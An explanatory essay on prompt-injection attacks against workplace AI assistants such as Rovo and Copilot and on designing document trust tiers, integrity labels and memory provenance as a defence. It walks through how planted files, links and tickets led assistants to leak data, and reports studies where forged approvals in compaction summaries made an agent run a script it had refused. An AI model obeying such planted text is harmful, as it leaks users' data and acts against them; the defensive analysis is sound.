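PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 2026) describes an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, which works across Confluence and the task-tracking software Jira. The victim uploads a "backlog guide" with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and Confluence pages, adds their contents to a web address on the attacker's site, and opens the address. The attacker then reads the contents in the site's server log. If the victim reopens the chat later, she sees sensible suggestions for her tickets and no trace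 of the leak.

PromptArmor found that turning off Rovo's web search didn't stop the attack, because the setting didn't remove the tool that opens web addresses. The firm says support tickets and connected outside apps could also carry the instructions, but it demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw in May 2026 and published its findings in August, after two follow-up messages got no further reply. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. It also questioned PromptArmor's "zero-click" label, since the user has to upload the file and make a request. However, the user never approves sending her data.

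### Attacks that arrive in a link

Varonis' *RovoBlast* describes another attack on Rovo, which exploited a flaw in the links that open its chat. An attacker could put a complete prompt into such a link, and when an employee clicked it, Rovo ran the prompt with her permissions. In the demonstration, Rovo leaked a private API key from Confluence. Even perfect control over who edits the wiki wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the prompt came in through the user's side of the conversation. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July 2026, according to The Hacker News, but it's unclear whether the fix also affected uploaded files.

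SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026, also began with a prompt in a link. The Cloud Security Alliance says that, like EchoLeak, it used an image to get the data out. The image loaded before Copilot's filter had cleaned the answer, and a Bing service fetched the attacker's address, much as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed this flaw too.

New ways to get data out of Copilot have kept appearing. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger extracted data through an HTML preview and planted instructions in Copilot's memory so that they would persist. Microsoft has patched those flaws. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reported ReLeak, a set of three similar zero-click methods for stealing data through Copilot.

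### Have real attackers done this?

The attacks from Slack AI to Rovo were all demonstrations by researchers. Salesforce reported no evidence of real attacks through the Slack AI flaw, and Microsoft reported none through EchoLeak. Neither report on Rovo describes an attack on an actual company.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because these attacks leave few traces. Slack AI did not cite the attacker's message, EchoLeak's email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and Rovo's chat looked normal afterwards. Anthropic points out that when planted text makes an assistant leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

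People have tried to manipulate assistants through web links and a software update, rather than through internal content. Microsoft found numerous attempts on the public web to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories. In its example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and the link contains a hidden prompt for her assistant to favour a certain cloud provider. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that provider for a large investment. Help Net Security reports that a July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt for the AI to delete files and cloud data. Amazon's cloud division patched it two days later.

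A single successful attack proves that a route exists, and vendors confirmed or patched most of the routes in these demonstrations. But the demonstrations can't show how common or reliable such attacks are. Security firms publish the attacks that work, and many sell protection against the problem they describe. Of the reports on leaks, only the one on Copilot Cowork gives a success rate, based on five trials.

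### What if the assistant trusted everything internal?

| Case | Who could write | Where the text sat | What the assistant could reach | Leak or harm | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Any member of the workspace | Public channel | The user's private channels | Link that the user clicks | Patch, details not public |
| ConfusedPilot, 2024 | Any employee who can share a file | SharePoint | Documents the user can open | False answer, missing citation or refusal | No known change |
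| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who can send email | The user's mailbox | Her mail and files | Image that loads automatically | Stripped links and images; reported option to exclude external messages |
| GeminiJack, 2025 | Colleagues, or outsiders by mail or invitation | Shared document, calendar or mailbox | All connected Google Workspace sources | Image that loads automatically | Separated two products, details not public |
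| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Author of a file the user uploads | Uploaded skill | The folder she selected | Upload to the attacker's account | Blocked uploads with a foreign key |
| Copilot Cowork, 2026 | Author of a file the user uploads | The user's OneDrive | Her Microsoft 365 files | Images in a message to herself | No known change |
| Rovo, 2026 | Author of a file the user uploads | Uploaded document | Jira, Confluence and connected apps | Web address that Rovo opens | No confirmed fix for this route |

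When the assistant read the planted text in these seven cases, the text was already in the company's chat, storage or mail, or in a file that an employee had supplied. A rule to trust any text inside the company's own systems would therefore have let all seven attacks through.

A stricter rule could trust only text from people with company accounts, which would exclude the EchoLeak email and a GeminiJack invitation from outside. The Slack AI and ConfusedPilot attacks would still get through, since in both the attacker is a member of the organisation or has taken over a member's account. The three uploaded files are harder to classify. If the software records the person who saved a file as its author, the rule would trust a stranger's skill once an employee uploaded it.

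Even a message written by an honest colleague can contain a planted instruction. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code, its coding assistant, a malicious prompt. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. According to Anthropic, the team then posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's AI agents read Slack, and the team added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

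The vendors' fixes rarely settle whether an assistant will follow planted text. The Claude Cowork fix is the clearest example of one that blocks a way to send data out. It stops one kind of upload but does not change how Claude reads the skill. After EchoLeak, Microsoft stripped links and images from external mail, which also removes a way to send data out, while the reported option to exclude external messages changes what Copilot reads. The public descriptions of the Slack AI and GeminiJack fixes are not detailed enough to tell which kind they are.

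Blocking a route by which data can leave is still worthwhile, because it can stop a theft even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. It doesn't help against an attack like ConfusedPilot, where Bob receives Eve's false figures in an ordinary answer and no data leaves the company.

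## How should a document's trust level be decided?

Many companies decide by location, trusting text from their own wiki or drive and distrusting text from the web. The security firm 8kSec describes an unspoken assumption in retrieval systems that everything in the index is trustworthy. Schneider warns in *RAG security* that companies probably aren't defending the boundary between their documents and the prompt.

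Careful research sometimes treats data as trusted because it is internal. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that restricts an assistant's actions according to labels on the data it has read. To illustrate its threat model, the paper describes a corporate database search that returns "confidential and trusted" information and a web search that returns public, untrusted information. The trusted label is reasonable for a payroll database that one program fills, but it would be wrong for a company travel page that 400 people can edit. If that page is labeled "trusted", later checks will also trust any sentence planted there. FIDES could work with a more careful label, and elsewhere the paper treats an attacker's email as low integrity even though it is in the user's own mailbox.

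### "Internal" describes the readers

When a company calls a document internal, it usually means that outsiders may not read it. The label doesn't show who wrote it. A job application is confidential because it contains personal details, but an outsider wrote it. A press release is public even though the legal department may have checked each sentence.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a scale that combines the two questions. Its levels run from untrusted through internal to confidential, and ordinary software outside the model checks each transfer of information against them. The scale works well against leaks because the software can refuse to email confidential material unless someone has explicitly declassified it, and can treat a public chat as a less suitable destination than a chat for signed-in employees.

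A single scale from "untrusted" through "internal" to "confidential" works badly for judging incoming text, because "untrusted" describes where a text came from, while "internal" and "confidential" describe how secret it is. A job application belongs at both ends of the scale because it comes from an outsider and is confidential. The scale also allows information to move up, so an outsider's text may enter an internal store. That doesn't harm secrecy, but if the text takes the store's label, it gains trust just by being moved. One of Bhattarai and Vu's sample rules stops the assistant from reading confidential files straight after untrusted input unless the user confirms. If messages in the employees' chat counted as internal, the rule would not be triggered when the assistant read a message that an attacker had posted from an employee's account.

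The usual remedy is to give each document two labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. Ray (2018), in lecture notes from Colorado State University, explains that using a single label for both purposes imposes conflicting constraints and can block all movement between levels. *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, points out that someone can introduce bad information without reading anything, whereas leaking a secret requires reading it first.

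Even when a store belongs to one person, others may be able to write to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which a malicious document or website added instructions to the app's memory of the user. The memory was presumably a trusted record of her preferences. The app then sent her later conversations to the attacker's server.

### How integrity levels fall

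The US military had a similar problem in the 1970s. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977), a MITRE report for the Air Force, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many people need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. Biba's integrity model gives every document and running program an integrity level separate from its secrecy level.

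In his strictest version, a program may read only documents at its own level or above, and write only to documents at its own level or below. This keeps bad information out of important files, but it prevents programs from reading many files. An assistant at the finance department's level could not read an ordinary employee's notes.

The low-water-mark rule is more flexible. A program may read anything, but after each reading its level becomes the lower of its own and the document's:

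*i*′(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)),

where *i*(*s*) is the program's level before it reads and *i*(*o*) is the document's level. The program may then write only to documents at or below its new level. If an assistant starts at finance's level and reads a page that any employee can edit, it can no longer update finance's own pages. Biba proved that under this rule information can never travel, through any chain of reads and writes, from a document to one with a higher level.

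He also admitted that the rule has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program's level doesn't rise again until someone restarts the program, so reading one low-trust document can lock it out of files it needs.

Biba considered a variant in which a document's level also falls whenever a lower-level program writes to it. He thought it unsuitable as a control, because careless use would lower every document to the lowest level and because it reveals a bad edit without preventing it. He kept the idea as an audit measure, the "corruption level", which records the lowest level of information that could have gone into a document. That record is still valuable to an assistant that has to judge a page before using it.

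*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) had described the general structure a year earlier. The model has a set of security classes, a rule for which class may flow into which, and an operation that gives the class of two pieces of information combined. The classes form a lattice, which here means that any two have a single lowest class into which both may flow. Denning wrote about secrecy, where combining a public fact with a secret one gives a secret result. For integrity the order is reversed, so a finance passage combined with a guest's passage can count only as guest text. If the levels are ranked in a single line, the combined text takes the lower of the two levels.

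Denning also showed that two lattices can be combined into a larger one, so a document can carry two labels, one from each. She distinguished fixed labels from labels that change with a document's contents. A wiki page needs a label that can change, because anyone's edit may make the old one wrong.

### The least trusted writer sets the level

These ideas lead to a simple rule. Give each writer *w* a trust tier *t*(*w*), and let *W*(*d*) be the effective writers of document *d*, including those who write through a feed. The document's trust tier is then

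*L*(*d*) = min *t*(*w*), for all *w* in *W*(*d*).

Suppose the travel company uses four tiers, from lowest to highest: outsider, any employee, owning team and reviewed. The first three describe the writer. A text can reach "reviewed" only when someone authorized to approve it does so.

A page should get the lowest trust tier among its feeds and direct editors, because an attacker needs only one account and one sentence. An average would be the wrong measure, since an instruction planted by one editor is no weaker when the other 399 are honest. The minimum is also easy to calculate, because the company needs only each feed's tier, not the names of everyone behind it.

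This rule can be too harsh. Finance had restricted editing of the travel page to five people, but the page's hotel table draws on a price list that an outside agency maintains. The rule therefore puts the whole page in the outsider tier, including the paragraphs that the agency can't edit. The company can avoid this by labelling the table separately.

The rule also ignores how many people can edit a page. A page that five salespeople can edit gets the same tier as one that all 400 employees can edit, although an attacker could use far more accounts to tamper with the second page. A company concerned about this could add a tier for small groups outside the owning team.

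Administrators are a difficult case because they can give themselves write access. Biba noted that in Multics, an early time-sharing system, anyone who could modify a folder could give himself access to the files inside it. He suggested a tool that would list everyone who might gain access to a file, as well as those who already had it. On a company wiki, that list would include the IT administrators. If the company treated them as ordinary employees, no page could rank above the ordinary-employee tier without a review, so it has to treat them as trusted for this purpose and protect their accounts accordingly.

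### Who could edit and who did edit

The minimum rule is based on everyone who could edit a page, but the company may also know who did. Suppose all 400 employees can edit the travel page, but its history shows that only finance staff ever have. The page's tier would be "any employee" based on permissions, but "owning team" based on its history. Biba allowed for refining the corruption level in a similar way, by tracing the data that had actually gone into a change.

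Labels based on a document's edit history are less pessimistic than labels based on who can edit it. This matters a lot on an open wiki, where anyone can edit any page, so labels based on write access would put every page in the same low tier and couldn't help an assistant choose between them. But history-based labels depend on accurate records, which may name an app or the owner of a hijacked account instead of the real author.

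Current permissions also don't show who could edit a page in the past. If finance restricts the page to five editors today, a sentence that somebody planted last year is still there, and a label based on the new permissions would give it a higher trust level. To be safe, the company has to base the label on everyone who could have edited the page since its last review. A page can also keep too high a trust level if the index stores that level and doesn't update it when someone opens the page to more editors.

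It is better to base the trust level of retrieved text on the page's edit history than on its permissions, as long as the software records every route by which text can enter the page. If a feed or an import leaves a gap in the record, the affected text should get the lowest tier of anyone who could have used that route. Permissions are still better for deciding which pages to lock, because they show who could change a page next.

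### Pages, passages and revisions

Labeling a whole page is simple, but one sentence from a guest can lower the trust level of twenty paragraphs written by the finance team. Labeling each passage avoids that and suits retrieval, since the model usually receives chunks instead of pages. However, the software then has to record who wrote each passage. Biba made the general point that a policy about parts of a file can't work if the system controls access only to whole files.

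How the software splits pages also affects trust levels. If it starts a new chunk every thousand characters, one chunk may contain the end of the finance team's paragraph and the start of someone else's, and the whole chunk then has to take the lower tier. Splitting at section boundaries makes this less common.

Passage labels can also miss changes in meaning. A rule on the travel page might tell employees not to send receipts to personal addresses. If someone deletes "not", the rule means the opposite, even though finance wrote every remaining word. The software has to count a deletion as an edit by the person who made it. A harder case is an employee who leaves finance's table alone but adds a line above it saying the figures are out of date. The table keeps its high tier, but the model may no longer use it.

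A revision, meaning one saved version of the page, is the safest thing to approve. Its text can't change afterwards, so it doesn't matter how many people can edit the page. The approval doesn't carry over to the next revision.

### The travel page in four tiers

All 400 employees can edit the travel page, considered here without its feeds, but so far only finance staff have. A second member of the finance team reads and approves revision 14. A salesman then changes the address for receipts, creating revision 15, which nobody reviews. Finally, a guest leaves a comment, and the indexing software, which had skipped comments, begins adding them to the page's text.

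| State of the page | Whole page, by who could edit | Whole page, by who did edit | Each passage, by who did edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | Any employee | Owning team | Owning team |
| Revision 14, approved | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Revision 15, unreviewed edit | Any employee | Any employee | Address: any employee. Rest: reviewed |
| Revision 15 with the guest's comment | Outsider | Outsider | Comment: outsider. Address: any employee. Rest: reviewed |

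A tier measures how much the company knows about where the content came from, not whether the content is right or useful. The salesman's new address may have corrected a mistake, and the guest's comment may be the most useful thing on the page.

After the salesman's edit, the company has to choose which revision the assistant will retrieve. It could keep using revision 14 until somebody approves a newer one, or it could use revision 15, marked with the lower tier. If the edit changes an address that receives money or private documents, the approved revision is the better choice. If it adds a note that a hotel has closed, most employees would rather see the unapproved revision than risk booking a closed hotel.

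### How a text earns a higher tier

Under Biba's rules, levels can fall but not rise. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney thought this was unrealistic for a business. In their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they objected that only a security officer or a specially trusted process could raise the level of new data, although taking in new data is the most common thing a business system does (reprinted in Katzke and Ruthberg, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, 1989).

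The Clark-Wilson model distinguishes constrained data, which only certified procedures may change, from unconstrained data, such as text typed by a user. A procedure may turn unconstrained data into constrained data if its certifiers have established that it will either produce a valid result or reject the input, for every possible input.

A program could check some parts of the travel page. It could accept a mileage rate only if it is a number within a plausible range, and a receipts address only if it is on finance's list. The range check would still let through a wrong but plausible rate. A paragraph of advice is much harder to check because no program can sort every possible paragraph into valid and invalid. A person has to read it, and their approval is a weaker guarantee than Clark and Wilson asked for.

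Such an approval is an endorsement, a deliberate act by an authorised party that raises the trust tier of specific content for a specific purpose. The purpose needs to be on record. If a reviewer checked the mileage rates against the finance director's decision, her approval is a good reason to rely on the rates, but not on a paragraph about visas that she skimmed. The record must also be kept outside the text, since anyone can type "Approved by Finance" at the top of a page. Bhattarai and Vu require a mark of origin that content cannot forge and that software outside the model verifies.

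Naming an owner for each page makes it clear who may approve changes, but it doesn't by itself make the text more reliable. A curated index adds more protection by copying approved revisions into a separate collection that only a few people can write to. The assistant searches that collection first, or searches only that collection when the answer will lead to a payment. This protection fails if other employees or programs can write to the index directly, because they could add passages that don't appear on any wiki page or in any edit history.

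The company can also take important facts from a source that its employees can only read. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) built a literature-search agent that can save references only from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science. The software gives a record the type "Trusted" only when it fetches the record from DBLP, and the function that saves references accepts only that type. The model can sort and filter the records, but it can't create a trusted one. The receipts address could similarly come from the finance system instead of the wiki. Somebody still maintains every read-only source, and if a DBLP record contains a mistake, the agent will save it as trusted.

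### Choosing the reviewers

Clark and Wilson also borrowed the separation of duties from accounting. In a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so no single employee can pay a fictitious supplier. In their model, whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. The equivalent rule for a wiki is that nobody may approve their own edit.

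How much requiring approval helps depends on who is allowed to approve edits. Suppose again that each account has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. An attacker now needs two accounts, one to write the edit and another to approve it.

| Who may write | Who may approve | Chance that enough accounts fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 finance staff | No approval needed | about 2.5% |
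| 400 employees | Any other employee | about 59% |
| 400 employees | Another person, from the 5 finance staff | about 2.1% |
| 5 finance staff | Another of the 5 | about 0.025% |

Review adds little protection if any colleague can approve an edit, because in a company of 400, attackers will often compromise two accounts in the same year and could use one to propose an edit and the other to approve it. Restricting approval to finance lets everyone keep proposing corrections, with about the same risk as on a page that only finance can edit. This is a strong argument for letting anyone suggest edits but only a few people approve them.

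The last figure is too optimistic because compromises within one team are often linked. However, the calculation also overstates the risk by counting cases where two accounts are compromised months apart. It also leaves out the attacker's easiest option, which is to submit a harmless-looking edit and let an honest reviewer approve it.

### What review costs

While an edit waits for approval, the assistant may give an outdated answer. If the mileage rate changes on 1 January and the reviewer comes back from holiday on the 8th, an assistant that uses only approved revisions will give the old rate for a week. Employees whose corrections wait for days may stop making them, and then the page becomes less accurate even if nobody attacks it.

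Reviewers also miss things. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error, such as users misreading permission prompts and administrators setting policies too loosely, among the basic problems a secure design has to allow for. A reviewer who reads a page in her browser won't see hidden text. She needs to see the text the indexing software extracts, with changes since the last approved revision marked. Even then, she may overlook one altered digit in an account number, especially if she has already read many edits that day.

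Separation of duties does not stop two insiders who cooperate. Clark and Wilson acknowledge this and note that auditors certify accounts on the assumption that nobody has colluded. A dishonest member of the finance team may not need an accomplice if her colleague approves her edits without reading them.

Biba set a document's integrity level by the damage that sabotage could do. A company can use the same test to decide which wiki pages to review, since reviewing all of them would be wasteful. The address for receipts and the bank details for refunds need a high tier, while the list of restaurants near the Lisbon office can stay open for everyone to edit. If a page's tier is too low for how the assistant uses it, the company can restrict who edits the page, review it, or stop the assistant from using it that way.

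### Current guidance

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), part of a widely used list of security risks, advises companies to accept data "only from trusted and verified sources". It also recommends regularly checking the knowledge base for hidden codes and poisoned data, and thoroughly reviewing data combined from different sources. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a 2026 edition of the list kept this category.

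The advice about trusted sources is sound, but the company still has to do the hardest part. Software can verify that a page came from the company's SharePoint site without identifying who wrote it. This check helps protect integrity only if "source" means the people who write the page and the feeds that supply its content.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends restricting both read and write access to the database that holds the embeddings. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises customers of its Bedrock Knowledge Bases to give the service's role only the permissions it needs, and to filter documents for security risks as they enter the index. Filtering at that point takes less work than checking every answer, but documents can change after they pass, so the filter has to run again after each edit.

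### Removing a poisoned page

When someone discovers a planted sentence in a wiki page, the company has to remove it from both the page and the index, because the index holds its own copy. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, recommends purging stale vectors, the embeddings of text that has since changed or disappeared. To do this, the company has to know which page and revision each chunk came from. If the indexing software didn't record that, the company may have to rebuild the index.

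The company should first block the page from retrieval so the assistant stops using it while people investigate. They can save a copy of the poisoned revision outside the index as evidence, then restore the last approved revision and index it again. Deleting the page would remove the planted sentence but leave employees without a mileage rate, and the assistant might take one from an older or less reliable page.

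The investigators then need to trace the feeds in both directions. If the sentence came from a spreadsheet, the next sync will put it back on the page, and any pages that copy from the travel page may contain it too. The account that made the edit also needs attention, as does everything else it has changed since the attacker could first have used it. Finally, someone should ask the assistant the questions that used to bring up the planted sentence and check the passages it retrieves, not just its answers, because the model may ignore a planted sentence one time and follow it the next.

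## What happens to a trust level when text is copied, summarised or rewritten?

A text's trust tier depends on a record of who wrote it, and that record often isn't copied with the text. Suppose someone posing as a hotel's bookkeeper sends the travel company a support ticket claiming that receipts for disputed stays now go to a new address. A support worker asks the assistant to summarise the week's tickets, and one line of the summary gives the new address. She pastes the summary into a wiki page of common questions. A month later, someone in finance notices that the travel page doesn't cover disputed stays and copies the line there.

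| Where the sentence is | Recorded author | Tier according to that record | Tier according to its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Outside sender | Outsider | Outsider |
| Assistant's summary | Support worker who asked for it | Any employee | Outsider |
| Page of common questions | Support worker | Any employee | Outsider |
| Travel page | Finance employee | Owning team | Outsider |

The sentence has risen two tiers without anyone endorsing it. This is an example of laundering, which is any transformation that makes untrusted text appear to come from a more trusted source. The two employees were honest and saved a line that looked useful. The summary made their mistake easier by presenting the address as company procedure and leaving out that the change was a stranger's claim in the ticket.

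### Where the origin gets lost

When someone pastes text from a ticket into a wiki, the clipboard carries the words and formatting but not the edit history, so the wiki records whoever saves the page as the author. Indexing can also lose the origin. If the software removes duplicate passages and keeps only the wiki's copy of a sentence, nothing in the index links back to the ticket.

Meeting notes turn speech into text that looks like the company's own. If a supplier mentions a new address on a video call, the assistant may include it in the minutes, which the organiser may then save under her own name. Even if the minutes name the speaker, a later summary of several meetings may leave the name out.

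Assistants also rewrite text for their own use. Long-term memory consists of notes that an assistant saves in one conversation and retrieves in later ones. Compaction replaces the older part of a single conversation with a model-written summary when the text approaches the limit of what the model can take in.

Several studies examined memory and compaction in 2026, but they tested single agents, not wikis with hundreds of editors, so applying their results to shared documents is an inference. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) came closest to the ticket case. In one of its tests, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document into its memory under the user's name. In a later session, the agent retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email. Software that checked only the memory's digital signature allowed the email because the signature was genuine.

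That test followed a script, so it shows how the mechanism fails but not how often. Ouyang and Hou also ran the workflow with live models and no defence. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never sent it.

A wiki could be more or less reliable than an agent's memory. Colleagues may spot and correct a bad line, and they can look up old revisions. But people can paste in text from anywhere, and the software usually can't identify its source.

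### Three laundering channels

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) gives a formal account of laundering and describes three channels through which an attacker's text can gain trust. In self-summary, the agent paraphrases the text into a note of its own. In a trusted-tool echo, a trusted tool returns the attacker's text. For example, the company's finance system might return a comment that someone copied from a ticket. In manufactured agreement, the attacker plants the same claim several times so that it appears well supported.

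Manufactured agreement can also arise by accident on a wiki. If employees copy the new address onto four pages, an assistant can retrieve four pages that agree, although they all depend on one ticket.

Louck's definitions start from a defence that gives each stored text *x* a level *D*(*x*), ranging from untrusted through agent-written to trusted. The defence is "malleable" if some sequence of laundering steps *τ* can raise that level without a trusted party's consent:

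*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*).

The first of three theorems is that a defence fails if it relies on a text's wording, or on a record of derivation that rewording can break. In the attack that proves this, the agent saves an untrusted text, paraphrases it, and acts on the paraphrase. The second theorem is that the software must record a text's origin when saving it, because without this "write-time origin binding" an attack again succeeds. The third is that origin binding is enough if untrusted text can support a consequential action only after two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user freshly approves the action.

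These theorems are about a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. A program called a model checker tried every possible sequence of steps. For the third theorem, it checked 3,270 states and found no violation. Louck also gives an argument, partly checked by machine and partly by hand, that the result doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions.

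The third theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the gate in the model enforces almost exactly the property that the theorem guarantees. The first is more informative for a company, since it means that reading the text more cleverly won't solve the problem. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, proved a related limit without restricting the size of the system. Let *p*ₗ be the chance that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*ₐ the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, then

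*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of record apart. It is 1 if they always differ and 0 if they look the same. If the false ticket reads just like a real hotel's, TV is 0, and a system that accepts real hotels' addresses from such tickets must accept the attacker's equally often.

### Two independent parties or a fresh approval

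Louck's defence uses software outside the model to label each text by the channel through which it arrives. Text from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, and an agent's own notes may inform an answer. Neither outside text nor anything derived from it may support an action by itself. A paraphrase of a web page therefore stays untrusted, and so does the output of a trusted tool if its input included the page.

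Two parties count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same source. For the receipts address, finance's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank might qualify, but two wiki pages copied from one ticket would not. The alternative is a fresh approval by the user, which works once and covers one specific action, so an attacker can't reuse it or change the recipient afterwards.

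Louck tested the defence on eight models from six vendors, against four alternatives.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing derivation | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that assume memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's origin binding | 0% | 0% |

The 68% in the second and fourth rows is the same as with no defence. However, Louck wrote the rival defences for the test, and one of them treats everything in memory as clean, so it could not have stopped a poisoned memory. The version that traced derivation trusted any text whose derivation was unclear. In a smaller test on three models, a stricter version that refused unclear cases cut the success rate of the self-summary attack from 78% to 0%, but the trusted-tool echo attack still worked 74% of the time.

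Origin binding stopped all 192 attempts in each channel, but with that many attempts, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as about 2%. The defence covers only actions, so untrusted text can still distort the assistant's answers.

### Does an open wiki meet the assumption?

All of this depends on the software labelling each text's origin correctly when the text is written, an assumption Louck states. That is plausible for an agent's private memory, where one program handles every write.

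An open wiki treated as a trusted source doesn't meet the assumption, because its text comes from up to 400 employees and from whatever they pasted. The address from the ticket would then arrive with a trusted label. Louck argues that requiring two parties limits the damage from one compromised channel, but the published algorithm runs that check only when a value comes from text labelled untrusted, so the address would pass without it.

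Labelling the whole wiki untrusted would satisfy the assumption, but the assistant would need confirmation before acting on any procedure in it, including those written by finance. Labels based on edit history are more precise, but they still attribute pasted text to the person who pasted it. Fei and colleagues do the same for conversations, treating text that a user pastes into a message as the user's own.

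Summaries that the assistant writes are easier to label. When the software sends 30 tickets to the model, it can record which ones it sent and store the lowest of their tiers with the summary before anyone saves it to the wiki. The label has to stay attached after that. If the support worker copies the summary from a chat window into a wiki page, the label is lost.

### Tracing where a note came from

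Ouyang and Hou try to preserve the origin by recording a note's "parents", the texts the agent had in front of it when it wrote the note. Each link between a parent *p* and a note *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) from 0 to 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the note. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside text, and the note takes the worst level among its strong links:

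*T*(*c*) = max *T*(*p*), for all parents *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the company chooses. If no link is strong enough, the system treats the note as trusted.

Under that default, the outsider's text can become trusted after a long chain of rewritings. Suppose a model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30% less than the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the text becomes trusted at the fifth rewriting. The company can avoid this by giving every text the agent had retrieved a weight of 1, but then a note inherits distrust from texts that had no influence on it. Both methods fail when a text's parents aren't recorded, as when somebody pastes a line into a wiki.

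*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) sets authority separately for each claim in a memory. A claim gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it, unless the platform has recorded a specific approval. A summary could then contain a mileage rate from finance and an address from a ticket, each with its own trust level.

The study used cases based on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software, with no defence in place. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the memories, 99% of the malicious cases were laundered, meaning that the memory presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The attack success rate, which counts cases where the agent took the harmful action, was only 8.3%. A company that counted only harmful actions would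 miss most of the laundered memories, and a different model might act on them later. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, attacks succeeded 49% of the time.

Naming the source in the text of a memory did not help. In a set of invented cases with the 3B model, attacks succeeded 87% of the time with ordinary memories and 97% of the time when the model had included notes on the source in the memories it wrote. A phrase like "according to a customer" may still warn a person reading the wiki, but software that controls actions needs a label stored outside the text.

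Xu and colleagues also tested their system with damaged labels. When 20% of the source labels were missing, the system treated the unlabelled texts cautiously and no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that succeeded fell to 81%. When 10% of the confirmation labels were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Wrong labels are therefore more dangerous than missing ones, and a wiki creates wrong labels when it credits pasted text to an employee.

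### Summaries of long sessions

The October study *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested compaction in nine open-source coding agents. Five of them turn the conversation into plain text before summarising it, with a short label before each message to show whether it came from the user or a tool. These five don't check whether a web page or file already contains such a label, so an attacker can write a line on a web page that imitates the user's label and falsely states that the user approved a command.

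In those five agents, the summary recorded the false approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field that the page's text can't change, and the same attack failed in all 15 trials on each. In pi, one of the vulnerable agents, removing the imitation label cut this rate from 87% to 6%, which is good evidence that the label caused the error. Developers can fix this with ordinary programming, either by marking such labels in outside text as data or by keeping the roles separate.

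Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete attack on pi. In one recorded session, the agent inspected the attacker's script and refused to run it. After compaction, the agent's summary still listed the script's risks but falsely added that the user had approved it. When the user asked what came next, the agent ran the script. The agent ran the script in three of the six sessions with the false approval in the summary, and in none of the five without it.

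Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was among the four that resisted, but Fei and colleagues found a different weakness in what happens after the summary is written. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. Security software that bases the assistant's permissions on the user's latest message will then treat a model's summary as the user's request.

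In one test, a user states her landlord's account number and then asks about a notice that contains an attacker's account number. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, she asks the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed this. On 15 October, OpenAI changed Codex's reviewer, which checks risky actions, so that it attributes compaction summaries to the assistant.

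The newer summarising models flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account, address or link, but they mostly failed to flag an account number written as plain data. The false ticket about receipts is more like the account number, since it only states where receipts go.

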